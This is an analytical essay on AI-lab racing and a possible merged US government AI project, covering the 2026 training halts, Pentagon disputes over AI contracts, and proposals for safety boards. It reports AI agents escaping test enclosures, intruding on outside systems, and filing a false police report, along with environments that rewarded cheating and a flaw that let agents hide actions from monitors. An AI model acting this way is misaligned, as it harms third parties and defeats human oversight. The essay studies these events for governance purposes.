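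OpenAI apparently did not keep even this promise. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never come close to receiving 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more processors. Leike's statement supports the general complaint but gives no percentage, and OpenAI never published how it would calculate the share, so outsiders cannot measure the shortfall.

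OpenAI's leaders could have given the team the processors they had promised, but they seem to have preferred other uses. The promise failed because nobody else could check or enforce it. Its failure therefore doesn't show that computing power is a weak means of influence.

Little is known about how companies have divided computing power among teams since then. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including some $5 billion on research and development, but the estimate does not separate safety research from the rest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, provides better information about one safety measure. By then, automated systems were monitoring the company's most capable models during training for signs of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI estimated that this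 required computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference being monitored (inference means running a model rather than adjusting it).

The figure resembles the old promise only by coincidence, and the two measure different things. The newer arrangement may last longer, because the Superalignment team had to ask for processors that other teams also wanted, whereas OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models above a certain capability. A research team that wants to run such a model has to accept the computing that monitoring uses.

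### The pauses of 2026

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It uses "environments", which contain the tasks, the tools the model may use and a way to grade the results. A badly designed environment can teach a model to cheat. An earlier stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict large amounts of text and other data.

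In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted parts of their work that summer and again in the autumn. Anthropic had also imposed a less visible freeze in April.

| Halt | What stopped | Reason given | Length | How work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
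| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments used in its main training runs | Flawed environments were appearing faster than reviewers could fix them | About a month | After repairs and a new review of each repaired environment |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in, and signs that its next model, Astra, had dangerous hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | With stronger isolation and monitoring |
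| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission during tests | Several weeks, longer for some | With software that detects and blocks escape attempts |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days | Without live internet access |
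| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | At least six weeks | Planned for January 2027 |

OpenAI's August halt had wide exceptions. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and the company moved its safety and alignment work into the newly secured systems first. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the halt. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that neither company came close to stopping everything; each stopped the parts of its work that it did not trust.

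The September halt was broader but shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October. During the halt, the company still used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their enclosures and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws. The models now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

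Anthropic had resumed most reinforcement learning by the end of August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better detection software, and the company gave no date for them. In October it cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that the agents had exploited weaknesses in websites, including some run by US government agencies, and that one agent had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder.

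So a chief executive can stop his own teams. In each case the work stopped, and no one has reported that a team continued under another name, as Soviet designers sometimes did. The halts also changed how the companies worked. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. The company had already held back one finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

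Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves, which had reason to look responsible. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

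### Restraint before and after an accident

Three of the five halts followed a model's escape or an intrusion into someone else's computers, so they are weak evidence of steady restraint. OpenAI's September incident came only about a month after the company announced stronger controls. Soviet leaders similarly became more careful after Komarov's death.

The April freeze is better evidence. Anthropic imposed it before the summer's break-ins, when its own staff found that environments were rewarding cheating. Staff also found that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. The company removed more than 10 per cent of the environments in use because they had problems, and kept them out until they were fixed. At about the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set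 conditions each team had to meet before returning to normal work.

But the freeze did not fix everything. Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a team overriding a warning. Anthropic does not say why it happened. The reviewers may have been in a hurry, or they may have stopped trusting the monitors after too many false alarms. Anthropic has since tightened the rules for dismissing a warning.

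The November delay did not follow an incident either, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make its models more capable to projects such as alignment. This was a sacrifice, though the year's earlier incidents had surely made it easier to defend. The new training run had still not begun in early December, so it was too soon to know whether Anthropic would keep to its standard if the work was unfinished in January.

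### Pressure from other companies

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before the essay appeared, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the company as caught between its safety values and Wall Street's expectations. A team leader at Anthropic who wanted to skip a check could therefore be thinking of OpenAI, the share price or a rival team inside the company.

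Competition between companies makes rivalry within them very hard to isolate. When Anthropic's engineers produced environments faster than anyone could vet them, competition with OpenAI was enough to explain the hurry. Clear evidence of internal racing would have to come from a time when neither team faced a threat from an outside company. No such case is public, though companies would have little reason to disclose one.

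OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their reinforcement learning at roughly the same time in the summer, so neither lost as much ground to the other as it would have by stopping alone. There is no sign that they arranged this. Anthropic distinguishes between a company's own decisions to put safety ahead of speed and a system that slows the whole field. It says such a system needs coordination between governments and industry, because a chief executive has no authority over competitors' teams.

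## Agencies, services and contractors competing over AI in the United States government

The US government would own a merged American project, and parts of that government already compete or quarrel over AI. In 2025 the Army blocked a chatbot that the Air Force had built. In 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) kept using one company's models while its parent, the Defense Department, was trying to get rid of them. Most of these disputes concern who may use or buy AI, not who builds the most capable models, so they are only indirect evidence about a merged project.

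### Two services and their chatbots

The Air Force Research Laboratory released a chatbot called NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, in June 2024. Leaders wanted to keep troops from typing sensitive data into commercial tools, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. It was free to every service, and about 700,000 people used it. The Army began its own chatbot, CamoGPT, the same year. The U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE* describes a small team of service members and contractors who wanted to make CamoGPT a program of record, which would give it a lasting place in the budget, and to develop a model that understood Army doctrine and acronyms. The experiment was becoming an organisation with an interest in its own survival, much as Downs would have predicted.

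On 17 April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks. Gabriel Chiulli, the Army technology officer who made the decision, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he did so because soldiers were using experimental chatbots in ways that put Army data at risk, the Army and Air Force might issue conflicting instructions, and the Air Force might stop paying for a free service. The Army's chief information officer told Breaking Defense (2025) that the Army also had to keep records of its staff's work with AI so that it could answer public requests for information.

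The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) states that NIPRGPT had an Authority to Operate, the approval that software needs to run on a government network. But Defense Department policy only encouraged the services to accept each other's approvals, so the Army did not have to accept this one.

Within weeks the Army opened its Enterprise LLM Workspace, which gives users access to many commercial language models through the company Ask Sage. Ask Sage soon announced a $10 million deal to extend the system to the Joint Staff, the defense secretary's office and the combatant commands.

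The Army blocked NIPRGPT, the Air Force's free service, just before launching a paid product, which looks like an attempt to win users. (Breaking Defense dates the block to May, after the launch.) But Chiulli was right to worry about the free service. According to DefenseScoop, the Air Force closed it on 31 December 2025, sooner than planned and without a tool for exporting users' data. The Army's decision also didn't involve racing, because the Army was demanding stricter rules than the Air Force.

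The Air Force closed NIPRGPT because the Pentagon's leaders had launched a common system, GenAI.mil, that December. It offers commercial models to more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. By February 2026 more than a million people were using it, and the department was about to add ChatGPT, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*. The services adopted the new system but made different decisions about their old ones, as DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026) reported in January:

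| Service | Its own tools | Decision after GenAI.mil |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | NIPRGPT | Closed it |
| Marine Corps | Older products | Moving away from them |
| Army | CamoGPT and the Enterprise LLM Workspace | Kept both |
| Coast Guard | Ask Hamilton | Kept improving it |

GenAI.mil, the common system, therefore ended only part of the duplication. The Army's case for CamoGPT is reasonable, since it now uses the tool for research and for work with Army data. The Workspace is harder to justify because its advantage shrinks as GenAI.mil adds suppliers. In January, the Workspace offered more than 23 commercial models, while GenAI.mil had only Google's. The Coast Guard normally belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, so the defense secretary cannot simply order it to close Ask Hamilton.

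The department has continued to merge tools. In June 2026 it moved a search engine for its policy documents into GenAI.mil, according to the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2026). Closing a chatbot is much easier than ending a missile program like the Thor or Jupiter, because no factory depends on a chatbot.

### The Pentagon, the NSA and Anthropic

The dispute over Anthropic began with the terms of a contract. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws and ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

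The Pentagon did not consistently treat Anthropic as a danger. Five days after the declaration, Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed the company that they were "very close" to agreeing on wording. The next day he said publicly that there was no active negotiation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which describes the email, also reported in late March that the military was using Claude extensively in the war with Iran.

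In April Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security flaws (relayed in Katz, 2026, *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning*). Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access to the model. Some defence officials still thought the military could not depend on Anthropic, while others in the administration wanted to settle the dispute so they could use its tools. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA by June.

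The New York Times published a fuller account on 16 August 2026, which also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). In mid-July, the Air Force told its contractors to remove Anthropic products from the software in weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later, the Pentagon suspended the instruction, pending the outcome of litigation. Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which summarises the Times report, adds that the Pentagon had let the NSA use versions of Mythos experimentally. NSA officials argued that finding and repairing weaknesses in military systems would be much harder without the model.

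The NSA therefore seems to have won an exception rather than defied an order. The White House could also restrict the agency. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a later model after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). Civilian agencies that wanted Mythos that month were still waiting for the White House to tell them whether they could use it (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*).

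Two courts then reached different results. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. She also blocked a government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

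On 25 September a court of appeals in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (myMotherLode). But it held that the second law concerns only a supplier's conduct, so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic had a bad motive. The Pentagon could reasonably fear that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude would stop it from working when the military needed it. The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, but other departments can still buy it.

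On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

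The Pentagon's leaders and the NSA do not count as rival teams, because they were not competing to build anything. They dealt with the same supplier, but Hegseth wanted one that set no conditions, and the NSA wanted the best available tool for its work. The result, a ban with an exception, resembles the shaky compromises that Halperin describes. If the director of a merged AI project withdrew a model as unsafe, an agency that relied on it would probably ask for an exception too.

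### Bodies meant to coordinate the work

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies the week before to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the name does not imply that superhuman AI exists. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law; Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the civil service; and Emil Michael, now the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

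The force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days in all, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities and on how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. It will then recommend how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. Hegseth is a member, and the force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so it could bring disputes like the one over Anthropic to someone able to settle them. But its four leaders all have other demanding jobs, a weakness it shares with the part-time committees that failed to coordinate American missiles in the 1940s.

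The force might settle disputes without slowing anyone down. Under its charter, it must plan for threats from AI while preventing "overregulation". Clayton has said "the risk of not being first is high", and he rejected Dario Amodei's call for companies to slow down together. Marshal Nedelin's commission also had full authority over the R-16 launch, but it did not slow the work because Nedelin, its chairman, was in a hurry.

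On 5 November the Justice Department announced a separate Super Intelligence Task Force, led by two of the attorney general's subordinates, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss. Its job is to keep foreign actors and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*.

Two older efforts belong to other departments. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests companies' models for dangerous capabilities, largely under voluntary agreements. The Energy Department runs the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of the national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, into a platform for AI research.

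These bodies have overlapping work, but overlap alone does not show that they are fighting. The public evidence of conflict is mostly about other parts of the government:

| Parties | What overlaps | Public evidence of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Air Force | Chatbots for office work | Strong: the Army blocked the Air Force's tool |
| Pentagon leaders and the NSA | Whether to use Anthropic's models | Moderate: mostly unnamed officials |
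| Super Intelligence Force and Justice task force | Misuse of AI by criminals and foreign actors | None |
| Super Intelligence Force and Commerce's testing centre | Judging the risks of new models | None |
| Energy Department and the Pentagon | Computing power and AI for national security | None |

The last three rows list cases where conflict could start if money or authority came to depend on them. The Justice task force and the Super Intelligence Force could instead divide the work, with one bringing prosecutions and the other writing plans. Both are so new that the lack of reported conflict means little.

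### Four contracts and what followed

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, agreements worth up to $200 million each. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) dates Anthropic's agreement to July. The department could spend much less than the combined maximum of $800 million.

The Pentagon was paying for access to the companies' models and for help in adapting them to military work. The companies would have built the models anyway, so this was not parallel development in the usual sense. Even the full $200 million would be less than 3 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024. If one supplier failed or withdrew, the Pentagon could turn to another.

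The Pentagon did not have that insurance ready when it needed it. Eight days before Hegseth's declaration, three other leading laboratories were still negotiating the terms on which the military could use their models, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Anthropic was the only company with a model on the most highly classified networks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that the number of cleared suppliers rose from one to eight on 1 May 2026. That was nine weeks after the declaration, which is quick by the standards of weapons programs, but the military was fighting a war at the time and kept using Claude.

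Having several suppliers does not protect against every loss. The NSA wanted Mythos even though the Pentagon had agreements with Anthropic's competitors, presumably because the agency considered their models worse for this work. Competing products can also share a fault, as the Thor and Jupiter missiles shared a fuel pump. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026, so replacing one with another would not reliably remove that danger.

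The contracts also gave the Pentagon bargaining power. While Michael was negotiating with Anthropic, he was working out an alternative with OpenAI, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Zvi's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. The companies that joined the classified networks in May accepted "any lawful use", the standard Anthropic had resisted, according to another Times report quoted by Currier (2026).

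The awards provided some insurance and kept the companies competing for government work. The threat of exclusion probably put more pressure on them than the money did. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, at least ten times the ceiling of its contract. The company had a legal reason to give a high figure, but even a much smaller loss would have exceeded what it could earn from the contract.

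It is less clear that this competition has led to racing. Kane and Chaudhry warn that the Pentagon is adopting AI faster than it can evaluate the technology, while its strategy relies on competition between small teams. An unnamed official told the New York Times that the department had integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release (*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, reprinted by ChinaTechNews, 2026). That leaves little time for the military to run its own tests. But officials justify their haste by pointing to China, and there is no public evidence that a supplier skipped a test to win Pentagon work from a competitor.

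Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was partly a safety measure, since the company said AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. If its competitors accepted broader terms to take its place, they were racing. They may instead have thought the law and their own technical safeguards were sufficient. Either way, the Pentagon wanted the restriction removed. Putting all the companies under Pentagon control would have ended their competition for the contract, but would also have left none of them free to refuse.

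## Whether a merged AI project would end racing or move it inside

The argument for merging AI laboratories is that they neglect safety because they fear a rival will get ahead, and that a single owner would leave them no domestic rivals to fear. If both premises are true, a merger should make AI development safer.

There is some evidence for the first premise. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious competitor was outpacing it. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) quote a former OpenAI researcher who guessed that the company's leaders put up with weak security because they would "lose all their power and chance at glory" if they tightened it and fell behind. He admitted he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.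 His guess also counts against the second premise, because the head of a team in a government project could lose power and glory to a colleague.

### Who proposes a merger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, predicted in June 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). They might form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies, on terms like those the Pentagon has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner fears that competing companies would race through the most dangerous period, and thinks a united effort could use part of its lead to work on safety. But he also says the project's director will have to build AGI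 fast, and he leaves open how the project would be organised.

Harris and Harris, of the firm Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, and their main worry afterwards was Chinese espionage. They think a national project would need a new, secure data centre and controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every task) unchecked. In their view, the project would also have to assess how well it could control its systems before deciding which capabilities to develop. They would balance that caution against "an imperative for speed", because they regard Chinese laboratories as serious competitors.

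Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies, modelled on the program that built the F-35 fighter. The US government would make the main decisions. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and later absorb the remaining laboratories by getting the newest chips first, and perhaps eventually all of them. Companies that stayed outside could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's. Belfield expects frontier development to go "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", and he concedes that this would bring more bureaucracy and less variety.

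The F-35 program has a lead contractor and subcontractors, so companies in a similar AI partnership would presumably compete for the lead. They would also have the right to withdraw if they disliked a decision. A company could threaten to leave in order to restrain a reckless government, or to resist one that wanted to slow the company down. That threat would be much weaker once the partnership controlled the newest chips.

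### How the race could continue inside

Laboratories would enter a merged project with their own leaders, model families, software and staff loyalties. Breaking them up would interrupt the work when the government most wanted results, so it would be tempted to keep them as divisions. Each division would want its own model to become the national one. Agencies that relied on a division's model would defend it, and so would contractors who had built products around it. With no other investor to turn to, each team would have more reason to take shortcuts to win, and secrecy would make those shortcuts harder for outsiders to discover.

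Earlier cases support much of this. Chengdu and Shenyang remained rivals after a merger, and the Chinese navy sponsored a fighter that the air force had turned down. There is much weaker support for the claim that such teams would also cut safety to beat each other. Even the Thor's missing tests have no proven link to rivalry with the Army.

Supporters of a merger can expect less racing even if they accept that teams would still compete. Winning teams would gain promotions and prestige rather than ownership of an immensely valuable company, and losing teams would keep their salaries. In the contest model, a smaller prize means less effort. A team that found a better safety method could share it without helping a commercial competitor. Most importantly, one authority could halt every training run on the same day, so no team would fall behind another by pausing.

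Cases also support these claims. Chelomei's bureau survived repeated defeats, the Manhattan Project combined rival ways of enriching uranium, and OpenAI and Anthropic halted their own teams in 2026. But the Air Force was slow to adopt the Army's fuel-pump repair, and Marshal Nedelin did not stop work on the R-16. A common owner makes it possible to share results and stop work, but the people in charge must still be willing to do so.

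### What Forethought compares a merger with

In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger would mean less racing between Western projects, "but maybe not a lot less". This is partly because of rivalry between teams within the merged project. They also compare the merger with separate companies under good regulation, which might already restrain one another. Companies can look for flaws in competitors' systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference. A merger could reduce racing more if regulation would otherwise be weak.

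Forethought is unsure what a merger would do to the race with China. Pooling American chips might lengthen the US lead and give the project time to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories and trying harder to steal American models. Pausing would also be politically difficult for a project founded to beat China. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging would do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power.

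One reader objected that the number of projects matters even if nobody races. The reader compared each attempt to build powerful AI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are dangerous, and argued that the world should make as few attempts as possible because a single dangerous system could do irreversible harm. One author replied that a single success might be enough to save everyone, for instance by producing a safety method that others could copy. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

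Suppose each attempt independently has a 40 per cent chance of producing a safe system, the same odds as in the RAND economists' example. Adding attempts raises the chance that at least one succeeds but lowers the chance that all n succeed, which is 0.4ⁿ.

| Attempts | At least one is safe | All are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

The reader wants every system to be safe, which favours one attempt, while the author thinks one safe system may be enough, which favours five. They disagree about whether a safe AI could protect people from a dangerous one. A merger does not settle this, because the table is based on the number of attempts, whoever owns them. If two teams in a government project each train a powerful model, that is still two attempts. The owner reduces the danger only if it permits fewer attempts, or examines the first model before letting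 anyone train the second.

Another reader pointed out that a single project would be easier to stop because fewer people would have to agree, and an author accepted this. The reader added that a government closely supervising several projects might also be able to pause them all.

Later replies weakened the hope that companies would compete on safety. One reader observed that several companies had released models that plainly lied, and that many customers, including the reader, had switched to these models because they were more capable. The person who answered, apparently one of the two authors, agreed and said they were more worried about racing than before, but still thought two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six.

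### Three ways to build the project

A government could combine the laboratories into one team building one model, keep two competing teams under a common safety authority, or leave the laboratories as divisions under a coordinating office. The table gives the likely result of each choice.

| | One team and one model | Two teams and a safety authority | Divisions and a coordinating office |
|---|---|---|---|
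| What people compete for | Senior posts and control of the design | Selection of their model and computing power | Customers, sponsors, computing power and credit |
| Who can stop them | The director | The safety authority, if it controls the processors | The office, unless a sponsor overrules it |
| Independent checking kept | Audits by people outside the team | The authority's tests and each team's review of the other | Several separately built models to compare |
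| Independent checking lost | Comparison with a rival model | Some, if the teams share methods and blind spots | Frank reporting to the office that divides the money |

Merging AI projects into a single team would reduce racing the most. Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind is the most encouraging precedent, because both sides went on to build the same family of models. But the person in charge might shut down a better approach, as Glushko did when he took over Korolev's old bureau. A reader of Forethought's note gave a similar example from nuclear fusion, saying that supporters of one reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government money for about half a century while alternatives went largely unexplored. Another reader disagreed and blamed the slow progress on the magnets and electronics of the time. A single team would also have no equally skilled group with its own model to question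 its results, and a foreign rival could still make it hurry.

Two teams would have that second opinion, much as Los Alamos and Livermore do when they review each other's warheads. They would also have a reason to cut corners before the government chose between them. The safety authority could remove this reason by disqualifying any team that skipped a test. Suppose each team has an even chance of selection, and skipping a test would raise one team's chance to 60 per cent. If the authority detects the omission with probability q and then disqualifies the team, the team's chance is

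0.6(1 − q)

This falls below 50 per cent once q exceeds one in six. The authority would not need to catch every shortcut, as long as teams believed it would act on those it found. If a shortcut raised the team's chance to 90 per cent, the authority would have to detect it at least 44 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why the reward for speed matters as much as the quality of inspection. One reader recommended a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that would reduce that reward. Under it, a coalition would develop several systems in step and train them at the same time on separate clusters.

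The authority would need its own testers and control over the processors. Its head should not come from either team. The US government made the mistake of putting an officer from one of the rival services in charge of the joint nuclear war plan.

Keeping the laboratories as divisions would be the easiest arrangement to set up and the most likely to move racing inside the state. Aschenbrenner's joint venture and Belfield's partnership could both end up this way, since the companies would join as companies. The Soviet missile ministry of 1965 left its design bureaus intact, and they kept competing. If a sponsor got half of all disqualifications reversed in the example with the skipped test, the office would have to detect one shortcut in three, twice as many as before. The office would also need full-time leaders, which the present Super Intelligence Force does not have.

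Davidson and Hadshar suggest instead that the single project should only pretrain models and test their safety, while private companies adapt the models and sell access to them. A reply under their note argues that this would prevent a domestic race to the bottom, because only one project could increase the computing power used in pretraining. This arrangement would limit the project's commercial power, but companies would still compete over reinforcement learning, the subject of at least three of the five halts of 2026. Some of the racing would probably move there unless the project also had to approve the adapted models.

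### What a safety board could do about rival teams

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should merge the laboratories, but she proposes ways to make such a project safer if it happens. Her proposal is the most detailed of those discussed here. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. The technical team would have to present a safety case to the board before and after pretraining, before any internal use, and before each expansion of a model's access. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

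Two other groups would watch the project from inside. An audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules worked. A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, without having to decide whether the risk was worth taking. Any technical employee could halt a training run through one designated contact, and longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Employees could also challenge a decision anonymously through a representative, before a panel ideally drawn from outside their own chain of command.

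These proposals address failures in the weapons programs. The board would make it harder for one hurried chairman to continue on his own authority, as Nedelin did. Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the analysts who track Chinese AI from the people building American AI, so that nobody could exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. The US services had no such separation when they used estimates of Soviet strength to argue for their own weapons.

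She does not discuss rival teams building competing models. The project she describes has several safety teams, each pursuing a different method, and she suggests that they meet regularly and merge if one method looks especially promising. Otherwise she assumes that a government project would avoid racing. She writes that it could set one standard for pausing that competition between companies would not undermine. She is right about companies, but rival divisions within the project could still lobby the board to relax the standard or approve their own model first.

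Most of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals would work with two teams after some changes. Each team could write a rebuttal to the other's safety case, so the board would not depend on the people who wanted its approval. The power to halt a run would need more care. She worries that someone might sabotage progress while claiming to be concerned about safety, and a rival team would have an obvious motive. The project could let employees halt only their own team's runs and send complaints about the other team to the auditors, who would have to answer within hours. The board would also have to review both teams at the same checkpoints, or the team it reviewed first would gain a lead.

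### If AI systems do the research

AI systems may eventually do most of the research themselves. Nobody has seen a merged project work this way, so what follows is conjecture.

A merged project could create new teams in days, without recruiting or training anyone, because a small group of people with enough processors could direct thousands of AI systems doing research. Teams would then compete mainly for processors, which would strengthen whoever allocated them. A coordinating office that controlled the processors might restrain its divisions better than Soviet ministries restrained their design bureaus, whose staff expected to keep their jobs.

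If AI systems did the research, they would have no careers or pensions to protect, but training that rewarded success could make them as determined to win as human researchers. If both teams used copies of the same model, the copies might cooperate more easily than people from rival laboratories. They would also probably miss the same faults, so a second team would add little independent checking.

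The faster research moves, the more progress a team would lose by waiting. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the example of AI systems that speed up development 30 times, which could require at least 30 times as many hours of human oversight. At that speed, a team that paused for a one-week safety review would lose about seven months of progress at the old pace, so it would be much more tempted to skip the review if a rival did not have to wait. She proposes a hard limit on the speed-up. A single owner could impose the limit on all its teams, but the limit would not bind Chinese laboratories, and any team that wanted to go faster could cite them as a reason.
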